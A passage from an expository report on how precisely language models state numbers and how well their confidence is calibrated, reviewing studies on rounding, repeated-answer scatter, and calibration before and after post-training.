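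If the three errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is 0.3 × √3, or 0.52. A 90% range extends 1.645 × 0.52 = 0.85 each way on the log scale, which is a factor of 2.35. For the harvest, that range is about 1,800 to 10,100 kilograms. The table shows how likely the true harvest is to fall within the range that each version of the answer implies.

| Answer | Implied range | Chance of containing the true value |
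|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,500–4,500 | 19% |
| 4,300 | 4,250–4,350 | 1.8% |
| 4,310 | 4,305–4,315 | 0.18% |
| 4,312 | 4,311.5–4,312.5 | 0.02% |

At most, only the first digit carries information. Rounding to 4,000 raises the typical error on the log scale only from 0.520 to 0.525. If the errors were all in the same direction, perhaps because the model misjudged the scale of a photograph, the combined deviation would be 0.9 and the range would be about 980 to 19,000.

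The textbook rule is to keep as many significant digits in a product as the least precise factor has. Here that factor is 8, so the rule gives 4,000. But the rule works only if the digits in the inputs are justified. Guesses of 14, 22 and 14 also multiply to 4,312, and the rule would give 4,300 even if those guesses were no better than the others.

Leaving the digits in can be reasonable, because the unrounded product is a good best guess and rounding at every step of a further calculation lets errors accumulate. The digits mislead only when a reader takes them as a sign of accuracy.

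*MaterialFigBENCH* (Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) includes a materials-science problem that shows the same mechanism in real answers. The models had to read a metal's maximum stress off a graph and calculate the load that a rod 12.8 millimetres across could bear. GPT-4o multiplied 450 newtons per square millimetre by an area of 128.7 square millimetres and typically answered 57,915 newtons. The expert grader accepted this because it rounds to an appropriate three digits. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 answered 58,000 or the equivalent, and the grader marked them wrong for rounding too far.

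That verdict is debatable. If the stress reading could be off by 5 units either way, the load lies between about 57,300 and 58,600 newtons, and two digits describe it better than three. Yoshitake and colleagues report that the more advanced models tended to give fewer digits, and that excessive rounding also spoiled answers to three other problems. A handful of problems can't establish a trend, but these models did not always err towards too many digits.

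### How often models round

Larger audits show a strong preference for round figures. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models divide the savings of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investment products. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of each model's percentages were multiples of five, although the prompt did not ask for round figures. If whole percentages were evenly spread, 20% would be multiples of five. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o.

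The finer percentages after a search need not reflect better knowledge. The models had looked up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions, none of which determines whether a client should hold 13% or 15% in bonds. Spreading money more widely doesn't fully explain the finer percentages either. Searching diversified GPT-4o's portfolios the most, yet the model still rounded nearly everything. GPT-5.4's portfolios became only slightly more diversified, but that model rounded much less. As Ross and Lo point out, no single allocation is correct, so there is no error to compare the rounding with. An allocation is also a decision, and an adviser may choose 15% because two points either way hardly matter.

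Stated confidence is more informative, because it can be compared with how often the answers are right. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 after each of about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Rounding did not prevent overconfidence. Even if 95 means anything from 92.5 to 97.5, that whole range is above 85.

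Dai and Wang also found that the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the finer 100-point scale. On a measure where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. One step on the shorter scale equals five points on the longer one, so dropping the digits in between lost no useful information.

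A model in *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) graded 1,000 student essays out of 100 and favoured multiples of five, with 65 the most common mark. This preference for round numbers depends on the task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers when they simply have to pick a number.

These audits complicate the charge of false precision. A model that rounds almost everything to a multiple of five isn't adding digits to look precise, but its rounding may have little to do with how much it knows. By scientific convention, a number rounded to the nearest five implies an error of up to 2.5. That range is too narrow for a quantity the model typically misses by 10 and too wide for one it knows to within 1. To show that rounding expresses uncertainty, one would have to find that the model rounds more coarsely when it has less information.

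### Repeated answers as a test

Asking a model the same question many times is one way to estimate how many digits its answer can support. If the replies are 43, 51, 47 and 55, the second digit is noise. This method doesn't require knowing the true value, so it works for forecasts as well as facts.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, turn this idea into a rule for dates and places. They ask a model the same question 20 times and keep the most specific answer that at least 16 of the replies support. In their example, the replies disagree about the day and month of Einstein's birth but all imply 1879, so the model should answer "1879".

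Their scoring gives 1 for a correct date, 0.54 for a correct year, 0.36 for a correct decade and −1 for any wrong answer. The values for correct answers are based on how far each one narrows down a thousand-year span on a log scale. If a model is sure of the year and has a probability p of getting the exact day right, naming the day scores 2p − 1 on average. This is higher than the 0.54 for giving only the year when p exceeds 0.77, and otherwise the extra detail isn't worth the risk.

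Ellinger and Groh trained four open-weight models to give only as much detail as their own replies supported. Average scores for dates rose by 0.18 to 0.77, so the untrained models had been giving too much detail. For the three smaller models, training also raised scores more than rounding every answer to the same level of detail. Their replies therefore contained information about which dates they could give in more detail, which uniform rounding would have discarded.

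The largest test of scatter in numerical answers concerns carbohydrate counts, which people with diabetes use to work out insulin doses. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* describes 26,904 queries to four models. Each model received each of 13 phone photographs of meals more than 500 times, with the same prompt and at the lowest randomness setting available. The prompt was adapted from an open-source system for automated insulin delivery.

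The table gives each model's median coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its answers for a photo divided by their average. The last two columns apply that figure to a meal with an average answer of 50 grams, assuming the answers are normally distributed.

| Model | Median variation | Median gap between lowest and highest answer | Answers within 0.5 g of the average | Answers within 5 g of the average |
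|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 9 g | 32% | Nearly all |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 23 g | 9% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 29 g | 8% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 47 g | 7% | 64% |

By this test, an answer to the nearest gram is too precise for all four models. Claude's answers were consistent enough to justify rounding to about 5 grams, while the other models' answers could barely justify rounding to 10. For a photo of paella, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers ranged from 55 to 484 grams, so even the first digit was unreliable. However, this range widens with more queries, so someone who asked only five times would usually see a much narrower one.

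Repeating the question with one photo still understates the scatter. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, photographed 20 meals twice, changing either the camera angle or the arrangement of the dishes. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 for the nutrients in each photo 60 times. If A and B are the two photos, the average squared difference between an answer for A and an answer for B has three parts:

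average squared difference = (mean for A − mean for B)² + variance for A + variance for B

Suppose a model's answers average 50 grams for one photo and 62 grams for another, with a standard deviation of 4 grams for each photo. The typical difference between an answer for the first photo and an answer for the second is then √(144 + 16 + 16), or 13 grams, but repeated queries about one photo would show a typical difference of only 5.7 grams. GPT-5.1 was less consistent overall than the older GPT-4o, mainly because its average shifted more between photos. Repeated queries about a single photo would have shown the two models to be about equally stable.

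### Consistent answers that are wrong

Scatter limits how many digits an answer can support, but a small scatter doesn't show that the digits are right. One of Diabettech's photos showed a cheese sandwich with 40 grams of carbohydrate, according to the bread's packet. Claude and both Gemini models estimated about 28 grams. Claude's 510 answers had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 grams, so "28 grams" would look fully justified by the scatter test, but every answer was about 12 grams too low.

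Repeated answers can share a mistake like this, so *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) uses scatter only as a first filter. It flags answers that vary widely and still requires those that agree to pass a separate check.

Zou and Liu's error correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 suggest that the shared part can be large. If the errors in two replies have a correlation of ρ across questions, scatter accounts for 1 − ρ of the error variance. The total error is therefore 1/√(1 − ρ) times as large as the scatter, or 3.5 to 10 times for those correlations. Judging accuracy by the scatter would overstate it by half a digit to a whole digit. Other tasks may have lower correlations, as the paella answers suggest.

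Diabettech concludes that scatter is the only reliable sign of uncertainty, because the models' own confidence scores barely correlated with accuracy (−0.01 for Claude and no stronger than −0.17 for the others). But the test used only thirteen photos, and the scores were general ratings from 0 to 1.

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, found nearly the opposite with newer models and a more specific question. They asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to predict chemical properties and state a standard deviation for each prediction. They asked each question three times and compared the scatter of the answers with the actual error. On three datasets that the models had not memorized, the scatter ranked the errors better than the stated deviation did in only 8 of 126 comparisons.

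Scatter estimated from three replies has a standard error of about half its value, so 500 replies might have done better. The stated deviations were also only weakly related to the error, with rank correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. On a fourth dataset, which most of the models had partly memorized, scatter did better in 24 of 42 comparisons. That makes sense, because a model that recalls a published value tends to repeat it exactly.

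### Comparing the digits with the error

No study seems to have compared the number of digits language models choose to give with the errors they make. Busch and colleagues came closest, in a check for memorization. They asked each model for published values to three significant figures, without example molecules, and counted how often the second figure was correct when the first was.

On the three unmemorized datasets, none of the seven models got the later digits right significantly more often than expected from the distribution of the published values. Most models could still rank the molecules to some extent, so their answers contained some information, but the test detected none in the later digits. On the memorized dataset, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the values to all three digits. An answer given to three digits could therefore have three reliable digits or barely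 one, and a reader could not tell which from its format.

This doesn't show that the models were falsely precise, because the prompt required three figures. The samples were also small, with 81 to 143 usable values in each unmemorized dataset, so the analysis could have missed a modest amount of information in the second figure. Matching figures is also a strict test, since 1.99 and 2.00 differ in every figure but are almost equal.

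A proper measurement would ask for single numbers without specifying a format or showing examples, and would use quantities unlikely to be in the training text. For each answer, the researcher would record the unit u of the last non-zero digit and check whether the true value lies within u/2 of the answer. If the orchard's harvest was 3,000 kilograms, the answer 4,312 misses by 2,624 times its implied margin of 0.5, and 4,000 misses by twice its implied margin of 500. The analysis would have to allow for unrounded answers that end in zero by chance, as about one in ten whole numbers do.

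An evaluation should also test whether rounding depends on the model's knowledge. It could do this by comparing the number of digits in each answer with the ratio between the answer and the true value. If answers to harder questions had as many digits as answers to easy ones, the rounding would be a habit unrelated to what the model knows.

Another check is to round all of a model's answers more coarsely and see when accuracy drops. Rounding to steps of size u adds an error with a variance of about u²/12. If the typical error is as large as u, rounding increases it by only 4%, so finer digits add almost no accuracy. The same check would suit probability forecasts. Typical human forecasters favour multiples of 10%, and the most accurate forecasters use single percentage points, but *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that finer steps do not by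 themselves mean better scores.

Researchers should also ask the same models for 90% intervals on the same questions. If a model answers 4,312 and gives a range of 1,800 to 10,100, the extra digits are only a matter of format, but if its range is 4,200 to 4,400, the interval is overprecise too.

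## Comparing models before and after post-training

Nearly all the language models in the tests so far had gone through post-training. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can help show what that training changed, because both share the same architecture and pretraining. Several developers publish both versions of their open-weight models, and researchers have compared dozens of such pairs. But most of these comparisons concern the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, and none appears to report interval coverage.

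### What the comparison can separate

Papers often call the released version of a model "instruction-tuned", but it has usually gone through preference training too, and often through training on graded tasks. If it is more overconfident than its base model, any or all of these stages could be the cause. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need copies of the model from just before and just after that stage, which few developers publish.

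The prompt usually changes as well. Tuned models use a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the model's reply. Base models only continue a text, so researchers often give them a few worked examples to continue. Accuracy can also change. If a model becomes more accurate while its confidence stays the same, it becomes less overconfident.

What most researchers measure also differs from what a user sees. Before a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. These token probabilities don't appear in the reply, whereas a stated confidence ("80% sure") or interval is text that the model writes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that either one can be well calibrated while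 the other is poorly calibrated. On the Fermi questions from Epstein and colleagues, for example, intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities had much higher coverage than the intervals it wrote.

Suppose a base model, asked for a 90% interval for the silver deficit, writes 100–300 in half of its replies and 150–200 in the other half. If post-training concentrates its probabilities, the tuned version might write the same interval every time. Its intervals would then be narrower on average if it settled on 150–200, but wider if it settled on 100–300. Evidence that post-training damages token probabilities therefore doesn't show that it damages stated intervals.

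### Expected calibration error

Most of these studies summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

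Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 40 with an average confidence of 55% and gets 60% of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. Papers usually write this as 0.11, and perfect calibration would give zero.

ECE ignores the direction of the error. The model in this example is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and both gaps raise its score, so a higher ECE after tuning does not prove overconfidence. ECE can also be zero for a model whose confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, such as one that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time. Small samples inflate ECE because chance produces gaps. With 500 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about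 0.04.

A set of 90% intervals is like a single bin in which every answer has 90% confidence. If 60% of the intervals contain the true value, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points.

### The first comparisons

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which includes calibration curves from before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities were close to its accuracy, and post-training moved them further from it. Developers have rarely repeated this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outside researchers can't make the comparison for the leading commercial models, because the developers don't release the base versions.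 Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller open-weight models.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) carried out the training stages themselves, starting from Meta's base model LLaMA-7B. For instruction tuning they used either Alpaca, whose examples were generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, whose examples were written by volunteers. Calibration generally got worse with each pass through the data. Alpaca did more harm, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its examples being too similar. After a single pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on exam questions than the base model. This suggests that much of the harm came from training too long on a small, uniform dataset.

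They then gave the Alpaca-tuned model preference training and found no significant further harm. But this was a mild form of preference training. The answers were ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people, and the team used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Zhu and colleagues had found that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning, so it may have limited the damage from preference training too.

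### The effect of the chat format

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat format, to separate the effect of training from that of the format. The table shows the ECE of the token probabilities.

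| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the first increase to instruction tuning, but it includes the effects of everything the developers did after pretraining. Accuracy also rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the chat format, so a loss of knowledge does not explain the tuned models' worse calibration.

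The effect of post-training varied widely between models. It added 32 points for Gemma 3 4B but only 2 for Llama 3.1 70B, and without Gemma 3 4B the average would be 9 points. For the two Llama models, the chat format worsened the results about as much as the training did.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, from 0 to 100%, in each of the four options, one at a time. This is closer to asking for an interval, because the model has to write a number. The average ECE of these percentages was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.61 with the chat format. A model that gave 100% for every option would score 0.75, because three of the four options are wrong. Post-training made the percentages less calibrated for all six models, but most of the error was already there in the base models, even though their token probabilities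 were nearly calibrated. Some of that error may arise only because base models are bad at following such a request.

Part of the chat format's effect seems to depend on whose answer the model is judging. The tuned models' stated confidence in an answer was on average 18 points higher when it appeared as the model's own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. People don't necessarily share this bias. Block and Harper's students rated their ability to estimate a quantity lower after writing down their own guess than after seeing somebody else's. No one has tested whether a model would also have more confidence in an interval it had written itself.

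### Pairs that improved

Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) had small open-weight models sort 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories. They compared eight pairs of base and tuned models. The tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model in five pairs and better calibrated in three. If tuning were equally likely to help or harm calibration, there would be a 36% chance of seeing harm in at least five of eight pairs, so this result is weak evidence of harm.

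The ECE fell most for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.220 to 0.085, and Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.173 to 0.066. The third model that improved, Llama 3.1 8B, is also in the six-pair study. Its ECE fell from 0.396 to 0.329 on the voice requests but rose from 0.066 to 0.167 on the six-pair study's exam questions with the chat format.

The two teams measured confidence differently, which may explain the contradiction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of four letters. Ganesh and colleagues let the model write the name of a category and used the probability of the whole text, which they describe as an approximate measure. A base model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer, making it look less sure of the category than it is. Tuning that taught the model to write only the category's name would remove this problem and could lower the ECE, even if the model were no better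 at judging which answers were right.

### One stage at a time

Some developers publish copies of a model from between the stages of post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two such series in *The Alignment Paradox*. The more complete one, Tülu 3, starts from Llama 3.1 8B and adds instruction tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and then training on tasks that a program can grade. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

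Huang and colleagues asked each version 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and counted the wrong answers to which the model had assigned a probability of at least 95%. These confident errors became more common at every stage, as did confident right answers, though more slowly. The paper's tables are inconsistent about the number of errors and about whether tuning raised accuracy, so the directions of these changes are more reliable than their sizes.

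These results conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that preference training did no further harm. The Tülu 3 series probably reflects ordinary practice better, because its developers trained it for use rather than as a small experiment. But confident errors also increased during instruction tuning and training on graded tasks, so preference training was not the only cause.

On the same questions, base models rarely answered confidently when they lacked the relevant knowledge, and usually spread their probability over several candidates instead. In every table, they made confident errors on fewer than 1% of the questions. Their token probabilities therefore reflected their ignorance fairly well, but this doesn't show that they would write a wide interval for an unfamiliar quantity.

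Huang and colleagues also ran three tuned models without the chat format. All three still made more confident errors than their base versions, and they conclude that parameter changes account for most of the increase. Their counts don't support this, because removing the chat format eliminated about half of the confident errors for one model and more than half for the other two. The format may therefore affect extreme confidence more than the 2.7 points in the six-pair study suggest.

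Two other experiments compared training methods. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made calibration worse. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), tuning on correct answers also gave much better calibration than reinforcement learning on graded tasks, which raised accuracy more but left the models overconfident.

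Neither contrast depended on human preferences. For DPO, the rejected answers in *Know When You're Wrong* were random wrong labels or blanks, and the model had already been post-trained before the experiment. The results suggest that some training methods produce overconfidence even when no human rater favours it. Huang and colleagues suggest that DPO does so because its objective rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers without limit. A reward model that scores confident answers higher could add to the effect.

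Tuning on example answers led to good calibration in these two experiments but poor calibration in the studies by Zhu and by Huang. One likely reason is that the examples differed. A model trained on the correct labels for a type of question can learn how often each kind of answer is right, but it learns little about this from general requests and answers. This may not be the whole explanation, because the second experiment also found good calibration on unfamiliar data.

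### Asking for a number instead of a letter

Exam questions have one right answer, so a model that knows the subject should be nearly certain of its answers. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, chose a task where certainty is rarely justified. They gave models ten facts about a person from an American census survey, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People who match on all ten facts can have very different incomes, so a calibrated model would often give a probability well away from 0 and 1.

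They asked the question in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they used the token probabilities of the two answer letters. In the numeric version, they asked for the probability itself and had the model complete a number that began with "0.". The table shows the average ECE for the eight pairs on the income question.

| Form of the answer | Base models | Tuned models | Pairs in which the tuned model was worse |
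|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.20 | 0.33 | 6 of 8 |
| Number | 0.21 | 0.21 | 4 of 8 |

When answering with letters, the base models tended to be underconfident and the tuned models overconfident. For example, Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points before tuning and overconfident by 22 points after it. The tuned models' probabilities were often close to 0 or 1 even when the prompt contained very little information. One tuned model became less sure when given only a person's race and place of birth, but its probabilities still varied far more from person to person than those of its base version.

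With numbers instead of letters, the pattern reversed, and the base models were more overconfident than the tuned ones. Cruz and colleagues measured this by subtracting accuracy from average confidence, so positive values mean overconfidence and negative values mean underconfidence. The tuned models were close to zero on average. The two groups still had about the same ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the signed measure but not in the ECE. GPT-4o mini had the lowest ECE of any language model with numbers, at 0.05 compared with its 0.24 with letters, but OpenAI has released no base version for comparison.

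This is the clearest evidence that findings about token probabilities may not carry over to the numbers a model writes. Both versions tested the same models on the same people, but tuning did serious harm in one and none on average in the other. However, the models are old, and they gave single probabilities rather than intervals.

Tuning can make written numbers worse too, as it did with the stated percentages in the six-pair study. The difference between the two tasks could matter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for the probability that a particular answer to an exam question was correct, and the model might be biased toward that answer. Cruz and colleagues asked how likely an income was for a given kind of person, so there was no earlier answer to favor. A request for a 90% interval is more like the second task when it asks for the range directly, and more like the first when the model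 has already given a best guess.

### Too little spread

Tuned models also concentrate their probabilities when the prompt gives the information needed to work out the correct ones. In one example from *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), the prompt described a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completed a sentence about the colour someone drew. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct value is about 50%.

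Lovering and colleagues measured this concentration with entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly and equals 1 bit for a fair coin. Across eight pairs, the tuned models' entropy averaged 0.50 bits lower on the marble problems, 0.36 bits lower on similar problems about trees or occupations, and 1.19 bits lower when the models drew a whole number from a short range. A drop of 1.19 bits is equivalent to cutting the number of equally likely options by more than half.

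The comparison is not entirely fair. Lovering and colleagues told the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text but gave the base models no such instruction. On the marble problems, the base models also put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours and the rest on other ways of continuing the sentence. Even with the instruction, though, nearly all the tuned models concentrated their probabilities too much.

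Such concentration would directly narrow intervals that researchers build from token probabilities or from the spread of repeated answers. Its effect on intervals that the model itself writes is unknown.

### Choosing a number and estimating one

The October 2026 study *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* measured the same tendency in a task with no correct answer. The prompt asked for a random whole number from 1 to a limit that ranged from 5 to 100. The study calculated the probability of each number from the model's token probabilities rather than by sampling replies. In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned model spread probability less evenly than the base model. With a limit of 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B spread probability fairly evenly across the numbers, while the tuned version put nearly all of it on 17. Other tuned models favoured different numbers, which were not necessarily the ones their base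 versions had favoured.

The models avoided round numbers only after tuning. The base models typically chose multiples of 10 at 92% to 112% of the rate expected if every number were equally likely. The tuned models typically chose them at no more than 12% of that rate, and almost never when the range went up to 100. That range gives the best evidence because the shorter ones contain only one or two multiples of 10 once the study excludes the endpoints, which models avoid for other reasons. The study also had to use different prompts for the two versions, although it fixed the start of the tuned models' replies so that both versions gave their number at the same point.

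This doesn't show that post-training adds unwarranted digits to estimates. A random pick has no true value, so an answer of 17 doesn't imply accuracy. Round numbers may just look less random than others. In an estimate, a round number is useful because readers take it as approximate. Tuned models that avoid 20 as a random pick may readily give it as an estimate. In the audits of investment advice and stated confidence, tuned models rounded most of their figures to multiples of five. To find out whether tuning changes the precision of estimates, researchers would have to ask a model the same estimation questions before and after tuning and compare the number of digits in its answers with their errors.

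### GPT-3, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 as forecasters

Gruver and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, came closer to testing numerical uncertainty. They wrote series such as monthly numbers of airline passengers as strings of digits and sampled many continuations from language models, which gave them a distribution for each future value. They scored these distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole distribution with the outcome. Lower scores are better, and the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

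GPT-3, a base model, on average beat standard statistical methods and specialized neural networks at forecasting eight real time series. GPT-4 did considerably worse than GPT-3, and Gruver and colleagues describe its calibration as much worse on series with random variation. They suggest that the likely causes are preference training and the way GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens. Citing the GPT-4 report, they say preference training was already known to harm calibration on question answering. They could make GPT-3 process numbers one digit at a time, which helps with forecasting, but could not easily do this with GPT-4.

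The comparison can't separate these causes, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 also differ in size and pretraining. Gruver and colleagues inferred the preference-training explanation from results on other tasks and did not test it on the forecasts.

Their results for Meta's LLaMA-2 are more informative, because each chat model has a base version of the same size. The chat versions usually had much larger forecasting errors, which differences in pretraining can't explain. But the chat models had gone through instruction tuning as well as preference training. CRPS also gets worse when a forecast is centred on the wrong value, even if its spread is right, so the chat models may have become worse at continuing a series of numbers without their forecasts becoming too narrow.

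Coverage, the share of actual values that fall within a predicted range, would help distinguish these possibilities. Gruver and colleagues plotted the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles for some of GPT-3's forecasts, but they did not report coverage for the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2. Even that figure would describe the spread of sampled continuations, which comes from token probabilities, rather than intervals that the models wrote.

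### The missing test of intervals

No published study appears to have asked the base and tuned versions of a model for 90% intervals and compared their coverage. This comparison is difficult partly because a base model may not answer the request. Researchers could first show it several questions with intervals already filled in, but the model might then copy the widths of the examples. To check for this, they could give both versions the same two sets of examples, one with narrow intervals and one with wide intervals.

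A series such as Tülu 3 would be best for this test because it includes a checkpoint from each training stage. Researchers would need to record each checkpoint's average interval width and average error as well as its coverage, since tuning also changes accuracy. They should also ask for 50% intervals, in case the model ignores the stated confidence level, and run the tuned checkpoints with and without the chat format. Asking each question many times would show whether the spread of the answers changes along with the written intervals.

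If the base model's written intervals were already as narrow relative to its errors as the final model's, the overprecision would come from pretraining, perhaps from text in which people give ranges that are too narrow. If the intervals shrank during preference training while the errors stayed the same, preference training would be responsible. Base models' well-calibrated token probabilities seem to be evidence against a pretraining origin, but their poorly calibrated stated percentages are evidence for it, and stated percentages are more like written intervals than token probabilities are.

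## What raters, reward models and graders favour

Preference training could narrow a model's intervals in four steps. Raters choose precise answers over vague ones, and the reward model learns to score precise answers higher. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, and its intervals shrink while its errors stay the same. If one of these steps fails, for example because raters don't mind wide intervals or because the training requests never call for an interval, any effect would have to be less direct.

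### Accuracy against informativeness

A wide range is more likely to be right but tells the listener less. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates in three studies and found that a model adding these two considerations fitted the rankings. In one of the questions, described in Yaniv and Foster (1997), *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, people saw two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and learned that the correct number was 159. About 90% preferred 140–150, although only the wider range contained the answer.

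The model measures accuracy by comparing the error with the width:

normalized error = |t − m| / g

Here t is the true value, m is the best guess or the midpoint of the range, and g is the width. The model then adds a penalty that grows with g, because wider ranges are less informative. The estimate with the lower total is better, and it isn't always the narrower one. The midpoints of 120–140 and 130–132 are about equally far from a true value of 159, but dividing by width gives normalized errors of about 1.5 and 14, so the wider range has the lower total.

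Suppose the penalty is a weight λ times the natural logarithm of the width. The totals in the United Nations example are then 1.4 + 2.3λ for the narrow range and 0.06 + 5.5λ for the wide one, so people would prefer the narrow range if λ were above about 0.42. If someone's average absolute error is E, the width with the lowest expected total is E/λ. The best range is therefore wider for harder questions, but it doesn't depend on the confidence level requested. If errors are normally distributed and λ = 0.6, this range would contain the true value about half the time, whether the question asked for 50% or 95%.

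Yaniv and Foster's 1997 experiments fit this pattern. Three groups of about 44 people answered the same 42 questions. One group gave ranges they would feel comfortable giving a friend in casual conversation, another gave 95% confidence intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The widths did not differ significantly between the groups, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 43% of the time. A post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern defends people's narrow intervals on these grounds.

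The preference for 140–150 is easy to defend, because its midpoint was slightly closer to the truth than the wide range's (14 away instead of 16). If both ranges had been 90% intervals, the narrow one would also have had the better interval score, 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 against 250. The wide range would have scored better only at stated confidence levels above about 92.5%. The example shows that people accept a near miss in return for information, but not that they reward overprecision.

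### Precise figures as a sign of confidence

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer studied reactions to single numbers in 2014. In their first experiment, 187 students read answers such as "2,611 miles" or "2,600 miles" and judged the people who gave more significant digits to be more confident, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In the second, 163 people guessed prices in a game with help from an audience. They preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 to those who suggested figures like $60, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* also reports.

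Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the digits added information to people's explicit confidence ratings. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) describe earlier experiments in which people relied more on precise figures, unless they had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or willingness to cooperate.

Interval width is a worse guide when choosing between people. In *Inferring accuracy for judges and items*, people who gave narrower intervals had lower hit rates, so a listener who chose advisers with narrow intervals would tend to pick ones who missed more often. Advisers may profit from being chosen this way. In experiments by Radzevick and Moore, reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped advisers sell advice, and competition for customers made them more overconfident.

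### Evidence that people accept uncertain advice

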